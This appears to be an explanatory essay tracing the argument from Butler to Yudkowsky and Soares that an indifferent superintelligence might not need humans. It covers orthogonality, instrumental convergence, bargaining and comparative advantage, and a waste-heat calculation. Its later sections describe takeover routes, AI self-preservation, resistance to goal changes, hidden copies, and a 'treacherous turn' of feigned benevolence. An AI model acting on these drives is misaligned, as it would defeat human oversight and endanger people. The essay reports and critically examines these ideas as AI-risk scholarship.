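# Why a misaligned superintelligence might not need humans: indifference, resource-seeking and the limits of cooperation

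## The claim and the terms it uses

Some AI risk researchers argue that a sufficiently capable AI system could displace humanity without any ill will. It would need only a goal that does not include human welfare, the power to pursue that goal, and no further use for people. An older, opposing hope is that machines will depend on people and so treat them kindly. The novelist Samuel Butler guessed this in 1863, and economists, legal scholars and heads of AI companies still offer versions of the idea. The dispute is about when an agent that does not care about people would still have a reason to keep them alive and well.

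The claim concerns a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains that matter, including strategy and technology. This is a stronger notion than artificial general intelligence, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of "frogs or fieldmice".

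Saying that such a system has "goals" implies little about its inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats an AI's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and that is enough here. The argument requires only that the system act as if it were pursuing something, not that it long for things as people do.

An agent is misaligned if its goals differ from what people want, whether or not it is hostile. Older writing calls such an agent "unfriendly", which suggests more malice than the writers intended. Indifference is a narrower condition. An indifferent agent gives no weight to human welfare as an end, so people matter to it only as means or obstacles. An agent that cared slightly about people, or cared about a distorted version of their welfare, would be misaligned but not indifferent, and that difference could determine whether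 anyone survived.

The argument has five parts:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. An agent can be extremely good at reaching its ends whatever those ends are.
2. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with security against interference.
3. People hold resources and are able to interfere.
4. A superintelligence could take what it wanted, even against human resistance.
5. Afterwards it would not need people.

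Most writers now discuss the claims about goals and about resources in the forms that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The thesis is therefore compatible with the view that a fully rational being would also be good, because a very capable planner might not be fully rational in that richer sense. He also allows small exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal.

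The orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are possible. It does not address how likely developers are to build a misaligned one, or how hard it is to build one that means well. The argument as a whole describes what a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to do if one existed, so a reader who thinks misalignment is improbable can accept every step of it.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, protecting one's present goals from change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He makes the claim about humans in a footnote to his conclusion, writing that they "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

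The claims about goals, resources and people describe a motive. They would be true even of an AI that would fail within weeks of humanity's disappearance because nobody would be left to repair the power stations. Circumstances determine whether a superintelligence could take what it wanted, and whether it could then do without people. These include robots, supply chains, weapons, the number of rival systems and who controls them. Someone can therefore accept that an AI would have this motive and still expect peace, if they think circumstances would prevent it from acting.

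Most objections that appeal to cooperation do this. Mohseni's survey of the hopeful views includes the economics writer Noah Smith and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who expect human work to remain valuable and so dispute the claim that an AI would not need people. The economist Robin Hanson relies on a law that all parties accept, which matters only if the stronger party cannot break it without significant loss. The computer scientist Yann LeCun instead expects AI to stay subservient because humans will set its goals, so he is denying that the AI would be misaligned.

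The full argument applies only to an AI that can both seize control and do without people, and an AI could have one of these abilities without the other. An AI that could seize control but still relied on human workers would have reason to rule people and keep them working. If it could run its own factories but would lose a fight, it would have reason to bargain or wait.

### Indifference without hostility

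*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces the physicist Stephen Hawking's 2015 answers to questions from the public. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking wrote. In a well-known illustration, he asked the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person in charge has nothing against ants and would not go out of their way to step on one, but the project floods the anthill anyway.

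Indifference alone does not kill an ant colony. People are indifferent to nearly all ants, and most ants live undisturbed because nobody wants the ground they live on. The ants in Hawking's valley die because the engineer wants their ground and nothing about them, whether their welfare, their usefulness or their capacity to make trouble, weighs against the dam. The risk to humans therefore depends largely on how much of the world a superintelligence would have a use for.

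The comparison to ants and a dam engineer fails in two ways, because people build AI systems and ants had no part in making the engineer. People choose the training, which gives them some chance to shape what the system cares about. They also own the data centres and supply the electricity, so the system relies on them for a period.

Ants also cannot bargain. Katja Grace (2023), writing on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the common argument that a superintelligence would not trade with people, just as people do not trade with ants. She argued that ants could do many jobs people would pay for, such as cleaning inside pipes or carrying adhesive to a crack in a wall. By her rough estimate, $5 of food a day would attract and support a colony of a million ants, which could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. The obstacle she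 identifies, which does not depend on these guesses, is that people cannot tell ants what the job is or promise them anything in return. If people could tell a colony even just that leaving the house would earn it a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

An AI can talk to people, so how people treat ants is poor evidence about whether a much stronger party would make deals with a weaker one. But Grace concedes that ants can do many things humans cannot, whereas AI systems will probably at some point do everything humans do. People would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if people could communicate with them. She replies that even a party with no skills can offer to get out of the way. That offer has some value only if there is somewhere to go that the stronger party does not also want.

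### Needing labour, needing humanity and keeping people well

People who expect humans and AI to live in symbiosis usually mean mutualism, which biologists distinguish from symbiosis. *Ecological theory of mutualism* (Hale and Valdovinos, 2021) defines mutualism as an interaction between two species that benefits both, while symbiosis refers to a close and lasting physical association. Symbiosis can be harmful, and *On the difficult evolutionary transition from the free-living lifestyle to obligate symbiosis* counts parasitism as a form of it. The article adds that dependence can be one-sided, since a parasite may be unable to complete its life cycle without a host that would do better alone.

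Biologists also measure benefit differently from how most people would judge their own future. The glossary of *Endosymbiosis* defines a mutualist as a partner that increases its host's fitness, meaning its survival and reproduction. A species can do very well by that standard while its members live badly, as hens in battery cages do. Mohseni therefore replaces fitness with well-being, and calls a relationship between humans and AI mutualistic if both do better than they would without each other. This report uses the term in that sense. Calling a relationship mutualistic does not imply that it will stay that way; *Symbiosis and the Anthropocene* warns that labels such as mutualism and parasitism give only a snapshot of relationships that may be fluid.

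Dependence is the degree to which an AI's success requires something that only people supply, such as labour or maintenance. Talk of symbiosis tends to run together three claims about it:

- The AI needs some human labour, for instance that of the technicians who keep chip factories running.
- The AI needs humanity, meaning the whole society of farms, schools and markets that stands behind those technicians.
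- The AI has a reason to keep people well off.

None of these follows automatically from the one before it. A farmer in 1900 who ploughed with horses needed their labour, and therefore fed them, shod them and kept them out of the worst weather. That need determined how much hay was worth buying, but it gave the farmer no reason to pasture a horse too old to pull, or to let a healthy one live as it would have chosen. The farmer also needed only a few good horses. The rest of the species could have vanished without harming the farm, as long as someone kept breeding replacements.

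Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. Owners no longer had a reason to pay for so many horses, though they had not turned against them. People today keep horses largely for sport and company, more because they like them than because they need them.

For people, Mohseni draws the corresponding distinction between the share of resources needed to sustain human labour and institutions and the share needed to keep people as well off as they were before AI. The first share could be much smaller, in which case an AI that depended entirely on human workers might still benefit from leaving them poorer than before.

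### What each side gets if talks fail

People can be worse off relative to either of two reference points, which are easy to confuse. The baseline is how each party would fare if the other were absent. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails but the other is still there.

Suppose that Ruth farms alone in a valley and brings in ten baskets of food a week. Karl, who farms elsewhere, also brings in ten, so each has a baseline of ten baskets. Working together on Ruth's land, they could bring in 24. Suppose too that they split equally whatever a deal adds to the total they would have if talks failed. The mathematician John Nash's standard bargaining solution gives this result when both parties care only about baskets. How much Ruth gets then depends on what Karl would do without a deal.

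| If talks fail | Ruth, no deal | Karl, no deal | Ruth, with a deal | Karl, with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl goes home | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Karl stays and takes over most of Ruth's land | 4 | 14 | 7 | 17 |
| Karl stays, but Ruth can burn six baskets of his crop | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Karl stays, and owns a machine that does Ruth's part of the joint work | 4 | 20 | no deal to make | no deal to make |

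If Karl would go home without a deal, the disagreement point is the same as the baseline, and any bargain that Ruth accepts must leave her better off than if he had never come. If he would instead stay and take over her land, she will accept seven baskets, because refusing would leave her with four. Seven is three fewer than she had before they met, so the arrangement is not mutualism, even though both sides accept it voluntarily, nobody fights and no food is wasted.

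This could happen without Karl being violent or even disliking Ruth. He might outbid her for the land. Mohseni likewise argues that the disagreement point with an AI need not be a war, and that an AI that could outbid people for land, energy and materials would lower what they keep if cooperation stopped. But an AI that could get everything it wanted without affecting anything people have would leave them at their baseline, however little they had to offer it.

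The last two cases in the table concern leverage, which is people's ability to withhold things from an AI or make it worse off. Because Ruth can burn part of the crop, she gets ten baskets again without burning any, provided Karl believes she would do it. Karl's machine can do the work he previously needed her for, which removes her other source of leverage and any reason for him to offer her terms. At present people have both kinds of leverage over AI systems, because they make the chips, run the power stations and can shut down the data centres. The claims that a superintelligence could take what it wanted and would not need people afterwards amount to a prediction that people will lose both kinds.

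## 1863–2014: from machines that need people to machines indifferent to them

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, dated 13 June 1863. Half in jest, he applied Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to clocks and steam engines. He argued that people kept the machines that served them and discarded the rest, and that this shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler wrote that in the course of ages people would find themselves the inferior race.

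Butler expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and thought they would probably live better tame than wild. He reasoned that the machines would need human help to reproduce, get fuel, recover from breakdowns and turn their dead into new machines. If humanity died out, he thought, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if they lost all their animals and foreign trade at once.

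Butler thought machines would depend entirely on people only until they developed reproductive organs of their own. He considered this remote, but noted that machines already helped to make machines and that people had every interest in advancing the process. He then reversed his advice and called for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if this was no longer possible, human servitude had already begun. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat his sentence about kindness as a conjecture to test with a mathematical model.

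Butler's standard of kindness was low. He believed that meat-eating had added far more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away, and by that standard a machine that bred people for its own purposes could be kind. His machines also had no goals. They had "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants", so they would have no use for more land or fuel than their servants brought them. The modern argument starts with a machine that pursues a goal.

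### Dependence as a passing stage

Nearly a century later, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider turned the hope of partnership into a technical proposal. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) begins with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider wanted people and computers to work in a similarly close partnership, with people setting goals and judging results while computers did the clerical work. When he tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on clerical preparation, such as plotting graphs or converting other people's data into comparable form.

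Licklider did not expect computers to need people forever, the way a fig tree needs the insect that pollinates it. He thought machines might well outdo the human brain at most of its functions, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers and 15 years to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years".

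He also described systems that engineers had meant to automate fully, where people stayed only to do the jobs that had proved too hard for the machine. Those workers have leverage because the system fails without them, but they lose it when an engineer works out how to automate those jobs too.

The mathematician I. J. Good (1959) pointed out in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a good enough machine could design a better one, after which people would no longer need to work. Whether utopia or extermination followed would depend on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Unlike Butler's machines, which would be kind because they needed servants, Good's would not need human labour and would be kind only if somebody had succeeded in making them so.

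Good (1962) wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He also worried that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for the runaway improvement that would result. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the paper's opening sentence, he reversed the dependence Butler had described by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine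 early.

The physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin came closer to explaining how Butler's condition might lapse. In *Artificial Life* (1990), published in a book the following year, they observed that computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms were not self-sufficient, because both needed people to create them. More advanced artificial organisms would at first depend on people in a similar way. Engineers would revise the organisms' blueprints, much as they already do for cars, and people and machines would both benefit. Later the machines could take over their own blueprints and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools".

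By then researchers had studied the machine reproduction that Butler wrote about. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann showed that a machine could in principle build a copy of itself from spare parts if it carried a description of itself. A NASA study group later considered lunar mining machines that would dig up aluminium and use it to make replacement parts and more machines, and concluded that 100 tonnes of starting equipment would be enough. Von Neumann worked out his full construction only as a pattern on an abstract grid, and nobody built the lunar mine. Farmer and Belin nevertheless thought economic incentives made some form of artificial life unavoidable. They wrote that it could be either the ugliest disaster on Earth or the most beautiful thing people ever made.

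In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences, since an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge listed human extinction as one possibility. He also passed on a remark by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler that governments with sufficiently powerful technology might decide "that they no longer need citizens". Drexler was talking about human rulers, who lose one reason to look after a population when they can get their work done without it, but the same reasoning applies to machines.

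Vinge doubted people could control such a mind by locking it up. If it thought a million times faster than the people confining it, it would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. He also doubted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. Yet he did not assume hostility, and thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one that evolution had shaped through "fang and talon".

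### Indifference in place of malice

If human hostility is a product of evolution, so is human kindness, and a mind built from scratch might have neither. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), made this point central to the argument, though his early writing still relied on the older contrast between kind and hostile machines. In a short article for KurzweilAI, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), he defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit humanity on the whole, and contrasted it with the hostile machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*. In the Singularity Institute's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he also asked whether an AI would be "safe or uncaring".

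By the end of the decade, the indifferent machine had replaced the hostile one. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In his scenario, the AI already has molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and can rearrange the solar system at its own pace without resorting to robot armies or blackmail.

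The institute's own summary, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), was more sober. It argued that AIs could be dangerous because they may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need to survive. Machines that could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy would probably not leave people enough to live on if other uses served their goals better. The paper added that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it became powerful, since being destroyed would stop it from reaching its goals.

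The line about atoms is the best-known summary of the argument, but it is misleading if taken literally. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the steel that the world makes in a year, and an AI short of raw materials would have far better sources. The land and power that people control would be much more useful to it than their bodies, since they farm more than a third of the planet's land and control nearly all of its power supply.

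Yudkowsky later put the point in economic terms, in a list of steps that he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to deny (quoted in Caplan 2016). In his example, an AI wants only paperclips, so leaving you alive has an opportunity cost: the paperclips it could have made instead. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but complained that the rest of the step about goals was too full of jargon to assess. The economic version of the argument is better than the one about atoms, because readers can then ask how large the cost is.

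### Why a harmless goal leads to resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) gave reasons why an AI would want resources. He considered a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Unless its designers took special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that a goal-driven system will have unless something counteracts it.

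Proving a theorem sounds even safer than playing chess. Suppose engineers give an AI the single final goal of proving Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

| Drive | Omohundro's reason | What the theorem-prover does |
|---|---|---|
| Improve itself | An improvement made once helps with everything the agent does afterwards | Rewrites its search methods and designs faster chips |
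| Be rational | An agent with inconsistent preferences can pay to go round in a circle and end where it began | Spends computing time wherever it most raises the chance of a proof |
| Keep its goal | A later version with a different goal would not pursue this one | Resists engineers who want to move it to medical research |
| Avoid counterfeit success | An agent that tampers with its own measure of success gets a high score and no result | Guards against accepting a file that is falsely marked "proved" |
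| Protect itself | An agent that has stopped running achieves nothing | Keeps copies where nobody can delete them |
| Acquire resources and use them efficiently | Matter, energy, space and time help with almost any physical task | Takes over more data centres and power stations |

None of these reasons is about people. People become relevant to the AI because engineers can switch it off and other customers use the power station's electricity.

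Bostrom's shorter 2012 list of five convergent goals came with exceptions. The theorem-prover has no reason to avoid being switched off if a copy with the same goal will carry on the work. Bostrom therefore thought that keeping the goal was in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. He also saw that an agent might change its own goals if others could inspect them and would treat it better for the change. This last exception could matter a good deal to people, because an AI might have a selfish reason to adopt goals they could trust if they could read its goals reliably and still had something to offer or withhold.

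Bostrom tried to persuade readers that great intelligence could go with such a narrow goal by challenging their sense of how much minds can differ. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly the same structure, so even two people who seem like opposites were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. The example may weaken an intuition, but it doesn't prove anything. A better argument for the orthogonality thesis is that skill at planning can serve whatever goal the planner has. Complete knowledge of human suffering would help the theorem-prover predict what people will do, but would give it no reason to relieve the suffering unless doing so helped it reach a proof. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly understands a moral fact will be moved by it. Bostrom avoids this objection by defining intelligence narrowly.

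### Becoming strong enough to take over

The theorem-prover poses little threat while it runs on one company's servers and engineers are watching it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines how that balance of power could change. Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. The book's key term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other means large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely.

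Whether a single system gets such a lead depends partly on how fast systems improve relative to the gap between competitors. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of the next. If going from roughly human ability to superintelligence takes one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival starts. If it takes ten years, several projects will be making the transition at the same time, and some may be strong enough to oppose the leader or report what it is doing.

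The theorem-prover may do best to look harmless and cooperate until engineers can no longer stop it, because they would switch off an AI that announced a plan to seize their power stations. Bostrom called the later change of behaviour a treacherous turn. A weak system that behaves well could therefore mean well or be waiting until it is stronger. Its good behaviour is still some evidence that it means well, because a misaligned AI might be bad at pretending or might not plan that far ahead.

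### Three routes from indifference to displacement

If the theorem-prover gained the advantage and no longer needed human workers, it could displace people by using up what they need, by harming them as a side effect, or by removing them because of what they might do. People would need a different kind of protection in each case.

Yudkowsky and colleagues described the case in which an AI uses up what people need. The theorem-prover covers farmland with solar panels and data centres, and diverts rivers to cool them. People lose because they and the AI need the same resources. They would be safe if the AI could get enough elsewhere, or if they were worth more to it than what it could make with the land, energy and materials that keep them alive.

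An AI could also harm people through side effects, without any such rivalry. A factory can poison a river without needing the fish. Similarly, the theorem-prover might have no use for farmland and still ruin it with dust, chemicals or heat. People's safety would then depend on how many extra resources it would take to do the same work cleanly, and on whether anyone could penalize the AI for the damage.

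People might also be a threat. They could shut down power stations, attack data centres with nuclear weapons, or build a second superintelligence with a different goal, which would be a far more serious competitor than people themselves. An indifferent AI could act against them for this reason without disliking them. The motive is strongest early on, while people can still interfere, and fades as the AI becomes more powerful. The AI would not necessarily have to kill people, since destroying the chip factories and watching for new ones might be enough. That would leave people alive but without control of their future.

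So an AI could endanger people as opponents in its first years, and as occupants of the land a good deal later. The earlier story of Ruth and Karl also left out a drawback of leverage. Ruth's power to burn Karl's crop got her better terms, but it also gave Karl a reason to take away her matches.

### The waste-heat example

Heat makes the side-effect route easy to calculate. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and Earth sheds heat only by radiating it into space. To radiate more, it has to get warmer. An industry that kept growing would therefore warm the planet even if it gave off no greenhouse gases.

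The usual version starts from human energy use of about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) and compares it with the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. Both figures hold up. The world uses around 600 exajoules of primary energy a year, an exajoule being a billion billion joules. Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives 19 terawatts. Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and Earth intercepts it over a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius:

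π × (6,371,000 m)² × 1,361 W/m² ≈ 173,500 terawatts

Earth reflects about 30 per cent of this and absorbs the remaining 121,000 terawatts or so.

The absorbed sunlight is thus about 6,000 times human energy use. Twelve doublings multiply a quantity by 4,096 and thirteen by 8,192, so waste heat would equal absorbed sunlight between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings. A warm body radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Doubling the heat that Earth must shed would therefore multiply its absolute temperature by 2^(1/4), or about 1.19. This would raise today's average surface temperature from 288 kelvin (15 °C) to about 342 kelvin, close to 70 °C.

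| Doublings from today | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 12 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 69 °C |

These temperatures are rough estimates. They leave out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which would probably raise them further. Even so, by the tenth doubling, much of the land people now live on would at times be too hot and humid for them to survive for long.

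How soon this would happen depends on how long each doubling takes. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would double every 30 years, and twelve and a half doublings would take about 375 years. If automated factories could double their own number every year, the same growth would take less than 13 years.

The calculation applies to energy that would not otherwise have warmed the surface, such as nuclear power or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have become heat anyway. An AI that relied on them would run short of sunlit land before it overheated the planet, and would displace people by taking that land. Machines also work less well when they are hot, so the theorem-prover would have a reason to limit the heat, but its limit could be hotter than people can bear. Putting new industry in space might also take fewer resources, in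 which case Earth might hardly warm. The example shows that ordinary growth could kill everyone without anybody intending it, but not that growth on Earth would be an AI's best option.

### What the 2025 restatement changes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They kept its core claims about what a superintelligence would want, whether it could defeat humanity and whether it would still need people.

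Yudkowsky and Soares mainly change the explanation of where an AI's goals come from. In the older examples, somebody gives an AI an instruction, such as to play chess or make paperclips, and the AI takes it too far. Today's developers do not write goals into their systems this way. They train very large networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the output improves, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to growing something rather than crafting it. A system trained this way can end up pursuing something other than what the training rewarded. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored ancestors who found energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligence to have a tangle of strange preferences that nobody chose.

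This version of the argument no longer depends on a foolish instruction, so writing a better one would not fix the problem. But it makes strict indifference harder to assume. Such an imprecise training process might leave a system that learns from human writing with some real regard for people among its strange preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares think any such regard would be too distorted to keep people alive and well. This is a prediction about training, which the orthogonality thesis cannot settle.

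Yudkowsky and Soares are also less committed to any one story of how an AI would win. Their book includes a detailed scenario, but they insist that the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without foreseeing its moves. They conclude that governments should agree to halt the development of more capable AI.

### What the argument assumes

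Writers in this tradition argue at length that an intelligent agent need not be kind, and they give good reasons why survival and resources help with most ambitious goals. Later researchers have tried to prove this second claim mathematically. The writers do less to show that such an agent would have an open-ended goal, could win a conflict with people, or could manage without them afterwards.

The theorem-prover has more reason to seize resources if its goal is open-ended. If its goal is to look for a proof for one week, on one data centre, and then stop, it gains little from seizing a second data centre. If its goal is instead to maximise the probability that it has found a correct proof, it will never be finished, because there is always some chance that it made a mistake or that its record of having checked is wrong. Bostrom made this point about an AI that is asked for exactly one million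 paperclips and could go on counting them for ever.

Once the theorem-prover is 99.9999 per cent sure of its proof, further checking can raise its confidence by at most one in a million. An agent that cares about nothing else would still use up a planet for that gain. An agent with even a slight preference against effort or disruption would stop long before then, although it might be just as indifferent to people. The outcome depends on how the agent weighs tiny gains against everything else, which neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence determines. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with many preferences will keep seeking resources if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. This is plausible for a large and untidy collection of preferences, but it depends on how strong that one preference is and on whether any of the others favours restraint.

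The claim that a superintelligence could win rests largely on analogy, such as with the power people have over chimpanzees. The analogy supports the idea that intelligence brings power, but it does not show how much intelligence an AI would need to defeat eight billion people who already own the equipment. The claim also rests partly on the definition of superintelligence, since people would struggle to resist any agent defined as far exceeding human ability in strategy and technology. Someone can accept this and still doubt that the first AI systems to outperform people in most fields would fit the definition.

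Writers have argued least for the claim that a superintelligence could do without people. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter relies on nanotechnology, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to invent whatever machines it needs. Butler had made his whole forecast depend on this point, and Farmer and Belin at least had a design for a lunar mine. An AI could be a better scientist than any human and still need human electricians for years. During that time, it would have to win without wrecking the power stations, chip factories and food supplies that it and its workers relied on, which would rule out many of the quickest ways to win.

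## 2009–2025: whether trade or low cost would lead a superintelligence to spare people

In 2009 Hanson argued that people should care less about whether future robots share human values than whether they obey the law, since both sides could profit from trade under a common law. The robots would not have to be kind, provided they found trade more rewarding than the alternatives. The economic theorem of comparative advantage seems to support this hope, since it shows that even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with one that is worse.

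The theorem concerns comparative advantage, which a producer has in whatever it can make at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partner. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, explains it with hamburgers and cat videos. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either one, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video.

| | Person | AI |
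|---|---|---|
| Energy to make a hamburger | 10,000 joules | 5 joules |
| Energy to make a video | 10,000 joules | 20 joules |
| Hamburgers given up to make one video | 1 | 4 |

The AI is far better at both jobs, which economists call an absolute advantage. But it gives up four hamburgers for every video it makes, while the person gives up only one, so the person has the comparative advantage in videos. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000. The AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that it would have used 20 joules to make. Any rate between one and four hamburgers per video would leave both better off than working alone.

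The AI gains 10 joules from this swap, so it does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them. But it would do much better by taking the person's 10,000 joules, which would be enough to make 500 videos.

### What a person costs to keep

People also use resources just by staying alive. A day's food contains about 10 million joules. If a person could turn all of it into videos at the rate in the example, they would make 1,000 videos a day, while the AI could make 500,000 with the same energy. If the person sold all 1,000 videos at two hamburgers each, the AI would save 10 joules per video, so it would give up 10 million joules a day to save 10,000.

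The resources that keep a person alive, valued at what an AI could make with them, are that person's upkeep. An AI that cares nothing for people does better by sparing them only if

gain from what people supply + cost of taking their upkeep > value of the upkeep to the AI

In the example, the gain is a thousandth of the upkeep, so nearly all the protection has to come from the drawbacks of taking that upkeep. These include the fighting, the destruction it causes, any punishment, and the chance of failure.

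*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* considers someone who uses a million joules a day to make 100 videos, when the AI could make 50,000 with the same energy. If the world were to last only that one day, the post argues, the AI would try to seize the energy even if its chance of success were one in 50,000. This assumes the AI would lose almost nothing if it failed. If failure ended the trade, the AI would lose the 1,000 joules that trade was saving it, and it would need a chance better than one in 1,000. If failure led people to shut the AI down, it would also lose everything it could have done with its own resources, so an AI with a lot to lose might not try to take one person's energy.

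This protection weakens the further ahead an AI plans, because a conquest takes energy once but the AI keeps gaining from it afterward. One person's food over a century contains about 100 megawatt-hours of energy. An AI that plans a hundred years ahead could therefore use almost that much energy to displace each person and still have a net gain.

Food energy is also a poor measure of what an AI would give up by sparing a person. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm on that much land would generate about 20 kilowatts on average, more than 150 times the energy in the food one person eats. But an AI that had plenty of power and was short of chips would gain little from taking the land. The resources that keep a person alive can therefore be worth little to an AI at one time and a great deal later.

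Keeping people well takes more energy than keeping them alive. Humans use 20 terawatts, or about 2,500 watts per person, which is some 20 times what people take in as food. The energy beyond food heats homes, moves goods and runs hospitals. An AI could find it worthwhile to feed its trading partners but not to leave them that much energy.

### Horses, colonised peoples and ants

The theorem compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each party can refuse a deal and keep what it has. It also assumes that making and checking deals costs little, and that neither party can replace the other with something cheaper. Writers on both sides of this debate often discuss three cases in which a stronger party faced a weaker one.

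| Weaker party | Could it keep what it had? | Could the two sides make deals? | Was there a cheaper replacement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses after 1900 | No, people owned them | No | Yes, engines |
| Native nations of North America | Only while they could defend it or find allies | Yes | Not for furs, for a long time |
| Ants | No | No | Not for some jobs |

Charles Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by 90 per cent in Europe, even though horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things. He explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which job to produce as much as possible, not what anyone earns. A horse's work could have some value but still be worth less than its hay and stable. The theorem of comparative advantage never strictly applied to horses, because they owned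 nothing and could not turn down an offer and go and live somewhere else. Their decline therefore doesn't disprove the theorem, but it is a reason not to rely on it without first establishing that people would keep what they own.

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses did. Engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a near-perfect substitute for people. People can use new technology to produce more, which horses could not. And people own the AIs, so they will spend some of the profits on things that other people make. These are good reasons to doubt that AI will displace office workers in the next few years as engines displaced horses in the 1920s. They apply much less to a superintelligence, which could replace people in almost any job and which nobody would own after a takeover. Better tools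 would let a person make more from a kilowatt-hour, but they would also let the AI make more from it. One reader of Tabarrok's essay concluded that if AIs can do everything people do with fewer physical resources, it would make more sense to get rid of the people and use their inputs to run more AIs.

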